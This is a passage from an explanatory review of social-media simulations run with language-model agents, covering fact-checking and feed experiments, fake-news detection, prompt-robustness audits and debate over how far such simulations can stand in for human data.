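The test also compares totals, so it cannot show whether the right agents liked the right posts. When the team split the sample into 52 demographic groups, people and agents differed significantly on at least one kind of reaction in 14 of them. With three tests per group and a 5% error rate, chance alone would produce about seven such groups if the tests were independent. The team suggests that agents simulate common groups best, but differences in small groups rarely reach statistical significance, and the team acknowledges that it had few minority participants.

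The moderation experiment began with 50 agents and ran for 40 steps, and about one news post in ten was false. The false stories came from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists track misinformation. The team compared four conditions:

- no fact-checking;
- community fact-checking, in which agents attach notes to posts and rate each other's notes, as on X;
- third-party fact-checking, in which a separate language model reviews posts and deletes those it judges false with at least 90% confidence;
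- a hybrid of the two, in which 70% confidence is enough if a post has community notes.

In the control condition, true posts attracted more engagement than false ones with all three models the team used for the agents. With GPT-4o, 450 true posts received 346 likes, comments and shares, or 0.77 per post, while 50 false posts received 12, or 0.24 per post. Studies of real platforms have found the opposite. The team suggests that agents skip posts they are unsure about and that safety training makes models reluctant to spread doubtful content. The choice of stories may also have contributed, because the team's collection of true articles favoured popular, non-political news, while the false ones were widespread misinformation narratives. The two sets therefore probably differed in subject as well as accuracy.

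There is little engagement with false posts for moderation to reduce in this control. Halving it among the GPT-4o agents would prevent six reactions in the whole run. The next table shows the number of reactions to false posts under each rule, with their share of all reactions in brackets. The GPT-4o figures for third-party checking come from the version that reviewed five posts per step without searching the web.

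| Model running the agents | No fact-checking | Community | Third party | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 (3.4%) | 35 (3.0%) | 374 (5.1%) | 249 (3.4%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 149 (2.3%) | 125 (1.3%) | 736 (4.8%) | 395 (2.9%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38 (3.3%) | 0 (0%) | 349 (2.5%) | 12 (0.1%) |

The team reports that every kind of fact-checking both suppressed misinformation and increased engagement with factual posts. The counts support the claim about factual posts much better than the claim about misinformation. Third-party checking increased reactions to false posts with all three models because it increased reactions to nearly everything. With GPT-4o and DeepSeek, it also raised false posts' share of all reactions. Only community checking lowered that share with every model, though barely with GPT-4o.

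On the reported figures, the third-party checker correctly identified none of the 36 false posts in the run with Claude agents, yet reactions to true posts rose from 1,120 to 13,508. Deleting false posts cannot explain that increase. MOSAIC prompts agents to watch for false content when fact-checking is on, and the changed prompt may have made them more active. Some of the increase may also be due to chance, since the team reports one set of counts per condition and no variation between runs.

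The team also scored the fact-checking itself. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really were false, recall is the share of false posts that were flagged, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With Claude, the hybrid system had 100% precision and 81% recall, for an F1 of 89.5%. Community checking alone scored 66.7%. The hybrid also came first with DeepSeek, at 62.3%, and beat the basic versions of the other systems with GPT-4o, at 63.6%. But when the team let GPT-4o's third-party checker search the web and review ten posts per step instead of five, its F1 rose from 32.6% to 65.5%, slightly above the hybrid. The ranking therefore depends on how much checking each system may do.

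Asking the agents why a rule worked would not give a conclusive answer. In a separate run with 161 agents, the team had agents explain their actions, and 13.5% of the explanations for flagging a post as problematic were positive in tone. The team warns that these explanations may not reflect what drives the agents' behaviour.

### Six changes to a feed

Larooij and Törnberg tested changes to the platform itself. Their 500 agents could post about news headlines, repost, and follow one another. The standard feed had five posts from followed accounts and five popular posts from other accounts. The team ran each version five times, with 10,000 steps per run.

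They measured political sorting with the E-I index, on which −1 is complete segregation, and inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every account has the same number of followers and close to 1 when one account has them all:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of followers of account i, x̄ is the average, and n is the number of accounts. The same formula works for the number of reposts each post gets.

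In the control runs, only about 8% of the links between partisans crossed party lines (an average E-I index of −0.84). A tenth of the posts received 90% of all reposts, and the Gini coefficient was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. More partisan agents had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11), but partisanship accounted for only about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

| Version of the platform | Followers of the most-followed account | Reposts of the most-reposted post |
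|---|---|---|
| Control | 203 | 243 |
| Newest posts first, instead of popular ones | 56 | 57 |
| Fewer posts that already have many reposts | 132 | 121 |
| More posts from the opposing party | 188 | 181 |
| More posts that score high on empathy and reasoning | 168 | 180 |
| Hidden follower and repost counts | 190 | 169 |
| Hidden biographies | 192 | 200 |

Showing the newest posts first reduced inequality the most, lowering the Gini coefficient to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts. But it did not reduce political sorting, and it strengthened the link between partisanship and influence. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the feed around them is neutral.

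Favouring empathetic and well-reasoned posts raised cross-party links from about 8% to 13%, which corresponds to an E-I index of −0.74. The gain is modest for an experiment of this size, since one of the five control runs also reached −0.74. This was the only change that clearly weakened the advantage of partisan accounts, though it made attention slightly more unequal. Showing agents more posts from the opposing party had little effect, as did hiding biographies. Hiding the counts made agents follow and repost somewhat more but didn't change the structure of the network.

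Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems may come from the basic structure of social media, in which reposts determine who becomes visible and gains followers. They write that the problems arose even without recommendation algorithms, but half of the control feed consisted of popular posts from accounts the agent did not follow, which is a simple recommendation algorithm. Replacing that half with recent posts removed much of the inequality, which suggests that the ranking rule strongly affects who gets attention.

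The six changes that Larooij and Törnberg tested may have failed to reduce political sorting because of the personas. When Michailidis and colleagues removed partisan sentences from the personas, the network became more politically mixed under a feed that favours posts from the opposing party, a rule that had achieved little for Larooij and Törnberg.

Larooij and Törnberg used the same personas in every run, so their comparison between feeds is still valid for those personas. Testing whether the results depend on the choice of personas would require running all six changes with at least two versions of them. If a change worked with only one version, nobody could say how well it works in general.

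The objection also weakens the claim that the results are upper bounds. Larooij and Törnberg made each change stronger than a company probably would, so they regard its effect as the most one could expect in reality. But if the personas make the agents less responsive to the feed than people are, a weaker version of the same change could have a larger effect on a real platform.

### Adding news and moving it up the feed

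Li, Wertz and colleagues studied ways of getting users to engage with verified news, using agents whose actions do not affect each other's feeds. They randomly assigned each agent to an unmodified feed of 40 posts or one of four altered feeds, and analysed the 13,835 agents that acted at least once.

All four altered feeds replaced randomly chosen posts with news. One had two news posts and another had four. A third put its two news posts in the first and third positions, and a fourth showed its two as if celebrities such as Rihanna or LeBron James had written them.

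| Feed | Reactions to news per step | News as a share of all reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| Two added, with celebrity names | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Four added | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Two added and moved to the top | 1.618 | 40.8% |

These figures are predictions from a statistical model of the logarithm of the number of reactions, so exponentiating a coefficient gives a ratio. The coefficient for two added posts is 2.136, which means agents reacted to news about 8.5 times (e^2.136) as often as in the control group. For posts moved to the top, the coefficient is 4.100, which gives a ratio of about 60. Differences between the agents' age, gender and education groups were much smaller. The largest gap between education groups was 0.188 on the same logarithmic scale.

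Adding four posts produced slightly more reactions than using celebrity names, but celebrity names produced a larger share. Compared with the same two posts under the names of news outlets, celebrity names barely changed likes but increased reposts about 2.7 times and follows about fivefold. An agent that follows Rihanna after seeing her name on a headline may not be interested in news. The agents' instructions also mentioned that they might see posts from famous celebrities marked as verified, which could have drawn attention to those posts.

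Much of the effect of moving posts to the top probably comes from the agents giving 70% of their engagement to the first three positions. In the control group, a post in the first position did equally well whether or not it was news. If the three positions shared the 70% equally, any two of them would collect about 47%. News received 40.8%, which is close to what position alone would produce.

People favour the top of a feed for a different reason than agents do, so Li, Wertz and colleagues caution against taking the size of the agents' preference at face value. They propose separating a post's rank in the feed from its place in the prompt. A researcher could label each post with its rank and shuffle the order of the text. If agents still chose the posts labelled first, their preference would at least depend on rank, but only a study of people could establish how strong it should be.

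### A comparison with YouTube users

Li, Wertz and colleagues compared their results with a field experiment by Yu and colleagues (2024), who nudged YouTube's recommendations towards news for real users. The treated users watched 1.01 more news videos per active day than the control group, and the share of news in what they watched rose by 16.29 percentage points. An agent's step and a person's day on YouTube are too different for a comparison of counts to mean much. The team therefore used "dose-normalised efficiency", which divides the effect on behaviour by the amount of extra news in the feed:

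efficiency = rise in news's share of engagement / rise in news's share of the feed

The control feed averaged 0.517 news posts out of 40, and the feed with two added posts averaged 2.489. The dose is therefore (2.489 − 0.517) / 40, or 4.93 percentage points. The share of reactions that went to news rose by 6.55 points, so the efficiency is 6.55 / 4.93 = 1.33.

| Group | Rise in news's share of the feed | Rise in news's share of engagement | Efficiency |
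|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, two news posts added | 4.93 points | 6.55 points | 1.33 |
| Agents, four news posts added | 9.86 points | 10.98 points | 1.11 |
| YouTube users | 11.99 points | 16.29 points | 1.36 |

Per point of news added to their feeds, agents with two added posts increased their engagement by almost the same amount as the YouTube users, but they had less than half as much news added. This comparison is fair only if every extra point of news has the same effect, and among the agents it did not. The second pair of posts added another 4.93 points of news to the feed but only 4.43 points of engagement, or 0.90 points of engagement per point of news. If that rate continued up to the amount of news added for the YouTube users, the agents' engagement share would rise by about 12.9 points, a fifth less than the 16.29 among people.

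An efficiency near 1 is also easy to reach, because agents that picked posts at random would score 1. News would receive the same share of their reactions as its share of the feed, so each extra point of news would add one point of engagement. The YouTube users and both groups of agents scored somewhat higher, so the comparison shows more than random choice.

Only the added news posts have been checked against a human study. Li, Wertz and colleagues know of no directly comparable human study for celebrity names or for moving news to the top, so the largest effect in the simulation has not been checked this way. They call the news-post comparison initial evidence, not a replication, because the two studies differ in platform, duration and behaviour measured.

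### Simulated reactions as an early warning

Simulations can also help with moderation by predicting which stories are false. Sharing patterns help detectors recognise fake news, but a new story doesn't have any yet. In *Ahead of the Spread*, Gu and colleagues use agents to simulate users' reactions to it.

The system first runs a small classifier on the article and stops there if the classifier is confident, which saves a lot of computation. Otherwise, agents with personas drawn from real users' comments see the story and can comment on it, forward it, like it or only view it. A few "verifier" agents, modelled on influential users, can also check facts and issue warnings. The system records who passed the story to whom and turns this network into a list of numbers. It combines this list with a similar one for the text, giving more weight to whichever seems more reliable, and predicts whether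 the story is real or fake.

Because fact-checkers have already labelled the test stories, the researchers can score every prediction. The system correctly classified 96.0% of stories from PolitiFact, 88.2% from GossipCop, which covers celebrity news, and 93.6% from the Chinese platform Weibo. The best competing methods reached 92.6%, 86.4% and 91.8%. The PolitiFact test set has only about 148 articles, so the difference on that set is about five stories. On GossipCop, a program that called every story real would be right about 77% of the time.

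In another test, Gu and colleagues gave competing detectors the first 30% of the real reactions to each story. The best of them reached 88.6% on PolitiFact and 88.1% on GossipCop, while the agent system reached 90.8% and 89.3% without any real reactions. Simulating every story, including those the classifier found easy, added 0.6 to 1.2 points of accuracy but used more than three times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes.

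A detector can label stories accurately even if its agents behave unrealistically. One PolitiFact story, which alleged an Obama-led coup and a plot to reduce the population, spread widely among real users but died out quickly among the agents. Gu and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's safety training. The simulation badly underestimated the story's reach, but the same failure could help a detector, since a story that agents refuse to share is probably false. The simulated networks resembled real ones on average, with a mean depth of 4.45 compared with 4.20 for the real PolitiFact networks, but the detector's accuracy does not show that any particular simulated cascade matches the real one.

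Prior knowledge may also have helped the detector. PolitiFact and GossipCop stories come from fact-checking websites, so DeepSeek-V3, which runs the agents, may have seen some of the verdicts in training, and the verifiers' tools could lead them to published fact-checks. A fairer test would use new rumours and cut off the verifiers' access to later information.

### Ranking options and predicting sizes

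Researchers often hope that a simulation can at least rank a set of options, even if it cannot predict how large their effects will be. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* points to large replication efforts in which language-model simulations sometimes inflated effects or contradicted the original findings. Inflation alone does not spoil a ranking. If a simulated effect is k times the real one,

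simulated effect = k × real effect

and k is the same positive number for every option, the best option in the simulation is also the best in reality.

The factor k by which a simulation multiplies a real effect can differ between options, so the simulation can rank them wrongly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that celebrity names increase real engagement with news by 4 points and moving posts to the top increases it by 3. If the simulation doubles the first effect and multiplies the second by ten because of how the model reads a list, the results are 8 and 30, and the weaker option ranks first. Ranking is safest among options that work in the same way, such as adding two posts or four, but their order is often obvious in advance. Researchers most want to compare options that work differently, and k is most likely to differ between those.

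The evidence that simulations rank platform changes correctly is weaker than it looks. Li, Wertz and colleagues propose ranking candidate changes in one simulated environment before field tests, but their human benchmark covers only one of the three kinds of change they tried. They therefore have no human data on whether people would respond more to celebrity names than to extra posts. If a study tested two changes on people, the order of their effects would match the simulated order half the time by chance. With four changes there are 24 possible orders, so a match would be much stronger evidence.

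Ranking feed changes also requires an agreed measure. Of the six changes Larooij and Törnberg tested, showing the newest posts first did best on inequality but made partisan influence worse, while favouring empathetic posts did the reverse. Which of the two ranks higher therefore depends on which problem matters more. That decision should come before the simulation, because afterwards it is easy to choose the measure on which a favoured option wins.

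Li, Wertz and colleagues suggest making predictions with agents and then testing them on people. Researchers can run these tests without a platform's cooperation by using browser plug-ins. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes studies in which volunteers install a plug-in that changes how their own feed appears but still see real posts from real accounts. It rates simulations low on ecological validity, the degree to which a study resembles the setting it is meant to explain. Plug-ins reach only people willing to install them and cannot change what everyone else on the platform sees, so they could not test a rule that deletes a false story for all users. They can reorder a volunteer's feed, so they could test whether moving news to the top has a similar effect on people to the one it had on the agents.

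## Repeating runs, changing settings and deciding what may be claimed

A simulated population can match real data but produce different results when its prompts are reworded. Fidelity is how closely simulated behaviour matches measured human behaviour, and robustness is whether a result holds under reasonable changes to prompts, models and settings. If the hospital story spreads as far among Marta's fellow agents as it did among real people, but only when the personas are bulleted lists, the match is probably luck. A result can also be robust and wrong, for example if a story dies out under every prompt because every model was trained on the same fact-checks.

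### Changing one setting at a time

Robustness tests also use matched runs, which here differ only in the setting under test. Both runs in a pair start from the same random seed, the number that fixes the program's random draws. The researcher repeats the pair with many seeds and averages the differences:

Δ = average over seeds of (outcome with the changed setting − outcome with the original setting)

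Sharing seeds makes small shifts easier to detect. If outcomes vary between runs with a standard deviation σ, and the two runs in a pair have a correlation ρ, the standard error of Δ over n pairs is

σ × √(2(1 − ρ) / n)

With σ = 0.05 and 30 pairs, the standard error is 0.013 if the runs in a pair are unrelated and 0.006 if their correlation is 0.8. The benefit of pairing can fade during a run, because the language model may answer differently each time and one different reply changes what the next agents read.

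The researcher then compares Δ with the claimed effect. If a feed change raises cross-party replies by 10 points, a half-point shift from rewording the personas hardly matters, but a 15-point shift makes the result hard to interpret. A significance test cannot replace this comparison, because with enough runs even a trivial shift becomes statistically significant.

### A hundred agents and four models

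In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, published in October 2026, a team at the University of Southern California used this procedure on a simulated debate about AI regulation. Each run had 100 agents and 15 rounds, and the agents' opinions never changed. By default, an agent had a 30% chance of acting in each round, saw up to five posts from its neighbours and remembered two rounds. The team ran every condition 30 times on each of four models.

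They measured how far agents replied to and reposted others with the same opinion, using stance assortativity:

r = (w − e) / (1 − e)

Here w is the share of replies and reposts that stay within an opinion group, and e is the share we would expect if agents ignored opinion when choosing whom to answer. If half of the interactions stay within a group and 40% would do so by chance, r is 0.1 / 0.6, or 0.17. The table shows how much r changed.

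| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas in prose, not bullets | −0.194 | −0.002 | −0.035 | −0.023 |
| Activation probability 0.5, not 0.3 | +0.068 | +0.103 | +0.108 | +0.107 |
| Memory window of four rounds, not two | −0.009 | +0.063 | +0.080 | +0.092 |
| Feed of ten posts, not five | +0.001 | +0.010 | +0.015 | +0.008 |

Activation probability had a significant effect on all four models, and the memory window had one on all but GPT-5.2. Feed size had a small significant effect on Gemini alone. Rewriting the personas changed GPT-5.2's result more than anything else in the table but barely changed Claude's, so a team that had tested only Claude would have concluded that persona format does not matter.

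Rewriting the bulleted persona as prose kept the facts but also changed how the agent's opinion was expressed, from a number between −2 and 2 with a key to words such as "strongly support". Either the layout or the new wording could have caused the shift. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same kind of action in 99.7% of matched decisions but picked the same account to answer in only 55.1%. The 55.1% figure understates the agreement because the team counted decisions with no target, such as staying silent, as mismatches. With prose personas, GPT-5.2 agents answered people from other opinion groups 5.2 percentage points more often, while DeepSeek agents did so 7.4 points less often, so averaging over the models would have hidden both changes.

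For comparison, the same team's earlier position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), varied how many of each agent's initial neighbours were like-minded, which theories treat as a main cause of echo chambers. Going from the least to the most like-minded network raised GPT-5.2's assortativity by 0.145, from 0.142 to 0.287. Rewriting the personas in the October runs changed it by more, 0.194.

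The two papers disagree about the smaller settings. In the May runs with GPT-5.2, doubling the feed raised assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277, and activation probability made no significant difference. In October, activation probability made a significant difference and doubling the feed did not. The October analysis paired runs by seed and corrected for multiple tests, while the May analysis did neither. But neither change affects the average difference, which fell from 0.030 to 0.001, so something in the runs or the measurement must also have changed. The disagreement shows that a robustness test with 30 runs per condition can fail to replicate.

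### The layout of a persona in a simple game

The clearest case in the October paper comes from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each of ten rounds, two players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect. They get three points each if both cooperate and one each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five and the other gets nothing.

Two copies of the same model played each other, both with the persona of a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was a short paragraph, about 97% when it was a table, and 23.0% when it was a bulleted list. The drop from paragraph to list was 75.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 62.0 to 88.3. The table used almost exactly the same phrases as the list, which suggests that the layout, rather than the wording, caused the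 drop.

Claude's cooperation was 77.7 points lower with the list than with the paragraph, Gemini's was 35.7 points lower and DeepSeek's was 1.3 points lower. GPT-5.2's cooperation changed by at most 19.3 points when the prompt's description of the game changed, and by at most 6.2 points when the presentation of the history of play changed.

Interaction between agents changed the size of these effects. The team also had each model play against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move. Against these strategies, switching GPT-5.2 from the paragraph to the list changed cooperation by an average of 27.1 points, about a third of the shift when two copies of the model played each other. Switching from the paragraph to the table changed it by an average of 58.9 points against the fixed strategies but only 1.2 between copies. Testing prompts on single agents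 can therefore lead a researcher to underestimate or overestimate how much a prompt choice matters in a population.

These experiments may explain some contradictions between earlier studies. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes one study in which language models forgave defection far more readily than people do and another in which a single betrayal made them defect permanently. The paper lists differences in the games, model versions and prompts as possible reasons. If the layout of one short persona can move cooperation by 75 points, differences in the prompts alone could produce a contradiction of that size.

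### Listing what could be changed

Researchers can't test every setting, so the California team made a list to choose from, the Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations (TRAILS). It separates changes to the simulated system from changes to how the prompt presents the same system. The examples below are based on the hospital story.

| Dimension | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Changes to the system | |
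| Model substrate | Run the agents on another company's model |
| Agent specification | Drop the 2020 vote from the personas |
| Internal state and cognition | Have agents update a belief score before acting |
| Memory and temporality | Lengthen the memory window |
| Interaction protocol | Raise the activation probability |
| Intervention design | Attach a fact-check sooner or later |
| Environment structure | Rank the feed by time, not popularity |
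| Population and scale | Use 1,000 agents, not 100 |
| Changes to the presentation | |
| Representational format | Write personas as prose, not bullets |
| Instruction hierarchy | Put the rules before the persona, not after it |
| Linguistic framing | Write "left" for "Democrat" |
| Context representation | Give the same history as a summary, not a transcript |
| Interaction sequencing | Let a different agent post first |

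A result that changes with the simulation's settings can still be useful. The team calls a setting context-relevant if it has a counterpart in the human situation, such as who follows whom. If a result holds only in some networks, the researcher has learned where it applies. Settings without a counterpart, such as the use of bullet points in a prompt, should make no difference. If they do, the result depends on how the researcher built the simulation.

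This judgement can decide the outcome of an audit, and researchers may disagree about it. For its claim about echo chambers, the team treated activation probability as irrelevant. But people differ in how often they log on, and a critic could argue that the higher clustering among busier agents is evidence about busier platforms.

### Auditing a claim about warning labels

The team's Social Simulation Audit Card turns the list into five steps. A researcher states the claim, sorts the possible changes by type and relevance, sets the tests and the pass mark in advance, reports the results, and limits the claim to what passed the tests.

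Suppose, using invented numbers, that warning labels appear to cut reposts of false stories by a fifth in a simulation. The researcher decides beforehand that the claim holds after a change in settings if the whole 95% range for the cut lies between 10% and 30%. Because the claim is about a difference, each change requires new runs both with and without labels, with 30 seeds in each condition.

| Setting changed | Reposts without labels | Reposts with labels | Cut | 95% range | Claim survives? |
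|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 160 | 20% | 16% to 24% | Yes |
| Personas in prose | 260 | 208 | 20% | 15% to 25% | Yes |
| Activation probability 0.5, not 0.3 | 340 | 279 | 18% | 14% to 22% | Yes |
| Feed of ten posts, not five | 230 | 184 | 20% | 5% to 35% | Unclear |
| Label reads "Disputed", not "False" | 200 | 190 | 5% | 1% to 9% | No |
| Another company's model | 150 | 147 | 2% | −3% to 7% | No |

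Prose personas raise the number of reposts by 30% but don't change the cut from labels, so the claim holds even though the simulation is sensitive to the personas. A researcher who reran only the condition without labels would have seen reposts rise from 200 to 260 and wrongly doubted the claim.

Of the card's four possible verdicts, this claim gets "implementation-sensitive", because it also fails on another model and no platform's users run on a language model. The claim would be robust if every change had passed with enough precision. It would be scope-limited if only the "Disputed" label had failed, because platforms do choose how to word their labels and the claim would still hold for labels that say "False". It would be inconclusive if the larger feed were the only problem, because those runs varied too much to show whether labels still reduced reposts. The researcher can still write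 that "False" labels cut reposts by about a fifth among agents on the first model, in the settings tested.

With 100 agents, 15 rounds and one model call per turn, this audit takes 180,000 calls, compared with 27,000 for the original experiment. Many of the audit's calls are for changes that a careful researcher would want to test anyway.

The team also audited its own results for GPT-5.2. It rated the claim that cooperation is stable as implementation-sensitive, because bullet points alone were enough to end the cooperation. It rated the claim that echo chambers form in the simulated debate as inconclusive, because it had set no threshold for what counts as an echo chamber. The May paper had called the same claim scope-limited, because more than half of all interactions stayed within opinion groups in the two more like-minded networks (54.2% and 53.8%) but not in the least like-minded one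 (46.2%). The choice of threshold can decide the verdict, which is why it goes on the card before the results.

### How much testing a claim needs

In the May paper, Ye and colleagues argue that a scientific claim should be no stronger than the robustness tests behind it. A simulation that only suggests an idea for further study needs just enough checks to show that the result does not come from a single prompt, seed or model. A claim about why something happens needs tests of the personas, memory, interaction rules and network. A claim about what a platform or government should do needs the most testing, because readers may take the simulated effect for a forecast. Claims need still more testing when the simulation is open-ended or the stakes are high.

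They answer three objections. One is that every method is sensitive to something, including surveys and laboratory experiments. They agree, but reply that other fields have standard ways of handling this, such as rerunning an analysis under every defensible set of choices, and simulations with language models have none. Another objection is that full audits cost too much. They suggest testing the settings closest to the mechanism behind the claim, trying several alternatives for each, and reporting what remains untested so that others can fill the gaps.

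The hardest objection is that language models are not people, so even robust results from them are not evidence about people. Ye and colleagues reply that claims which hold across models and prompts deserve more weight than those that do not, though less than evidence from human participants. This is true, but it concedes the main point, because four models trained on similar text can agree with one another and all be wrong about people. The team itself states that generalising to human behaviour requires separate validation.

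### What published studies check

In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg systematically reviewed simulations with language-model agents and found that researchers still pay too little attention to validation. Schwager and colleagues describe a "validation crisis" in which many studies rely on overall statistics or on people judging whether the output looks plausible.

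Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 prominent studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their agents with some real-world evidence, and all fourteen checked whether the average behaviour matched. Only nine checked the variance, or how much the agents differed from one another, and most of these found that the agents varied less than people do. Twenty of the 21 studies tested changes of setting, but nine of those did so only partially.

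Variety among agents matters because a crowd's average does not determine its behaviour. Suppose 100 people each share a rumour once a certain number of others have shared it. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person shares it unprompted, which triggers the second, and eventually everyone shares it. If all 100 have a threshold of 50, the average is almost the same, but nobody shares it. Granovetter described this in his 1978 threshold models, which Wu and colleagues cite. A simulation whose agents are too alike could therefore match the average user and still badly mispredict how a rumour spreads.

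### The dispute over what may be concluded

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) take the most ambitious position in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They aim for data that researchers can use as if it came from human participants. The best argument for this is that human studies are slow and expensive, and some are impossible, while the known faults of simulations, such as bias and too little variety, are engineering problems that researchers can measure and reduce. In the largest comparison that Hullman and colleagues discuss, language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects from 156 published experiments.

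However, in the same comparison, language models found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human studies had found none, depending on the model. If one model had both this rate and the earlier one, it would report an effect about as often when there was none as when there was one, so its positive results would carry almost no information.

Larooij and Törnberg's best argument is that language models may make agent-based simulations harder to validate. Older agent-based models had unrealistic agents, and their results were already hard to validate. Language models may make the agents more realistic, but they are black boxes that are difficult to interpret, standardise and replicate. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) adds that this opacity also undermines the older practice of checking a model's structure as well as its output. Li and Tao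 take a similar stance in the title of *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026).

Wu and colleagues take a middle position. They think simulations are useful for explaining social patterns and generating hypotheses, but they would limit claims according to which parts of the agents' behaviour match that of real people. If the agents are right on average but vary too little, a researcher may describe a broad pattern, such as a network splitting into camps, but should be wary of exact proportions and should not interpret any single agent's path. If the average is also wrong, researchers may learn little about people from the simulation.

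Anthis and colleagues also want verified data, and Larooij and Törnberg do not claim that validation is impossible, so their positions are closer than they sound. They differ mainly over whether a match in one setting is a reason to trust the simulation in the next, and on that question the sceptics have the better case for now. Hullman and colleagues show that replacing people with a model is safe only if the model has not seen the test material in training and its errors do not distort the quantity under study. High accuracy does not guarantee the second condition. In one demonstration, labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This happens when errors vary with the thing under study, for example if agents overstate sharing among Republicans and understate it among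 Democrats.

### Combining agents with people

Hullman and colleagues recommend using both kinds of data when the aim is to confirm a hypothesis. The researcher collects answers from some people, simulates those same people, and also simulates many more. One estimate of the average answer, from a method called prediction-powered inference, is

estimate = human average − λ × (average of the matching agents − average of the additional agents)

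Suppose 200 people rate the hospital rumour's accuracy at 3.2 on average, agents simulating those people rate it at 3.8, and 10,000 additional agents rate it at 3.7. The agents are 0.6 points too trusting, but that error appears in both agent averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining 0.1 difference suggests that the 200 people were slightly more trusting than the population. With λ = 1, the estimate falls to 3.1. The researcher chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the agents turn out to be useless, λ goes to zero and the estimate uses only the human data.

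Adding simulated answers to human data has produced only small gains so far. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to adding at most 1,275 human decisions, an increase of about 13%. Two surveys with 100 human answers each gained up to 14%. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has collected enough human data to measure the agents' errors still needs the agents.

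The method also suits surveys better than simulated networks because it assumes that each answer is independent of the others, which is not true of agents on a platform. To correct a simulated cascade in the same way, a researcher would need many human populations, each with a matching simulation.

Hullman and colleagues see less risk in early, exploratory work when researchers simulate first and then test the most promising ideas on people. Small effects are still a problem. In one set of four simulated experiments, the model predicted the right direction for 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. Many effects in social science are small, so a simulation may be least reliable for the effects that are hardest to detect in people. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish their human results together with an account of how they used simulations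 to choose the studies. Over time, this would show how far simulated rankings can be trusted in each field.
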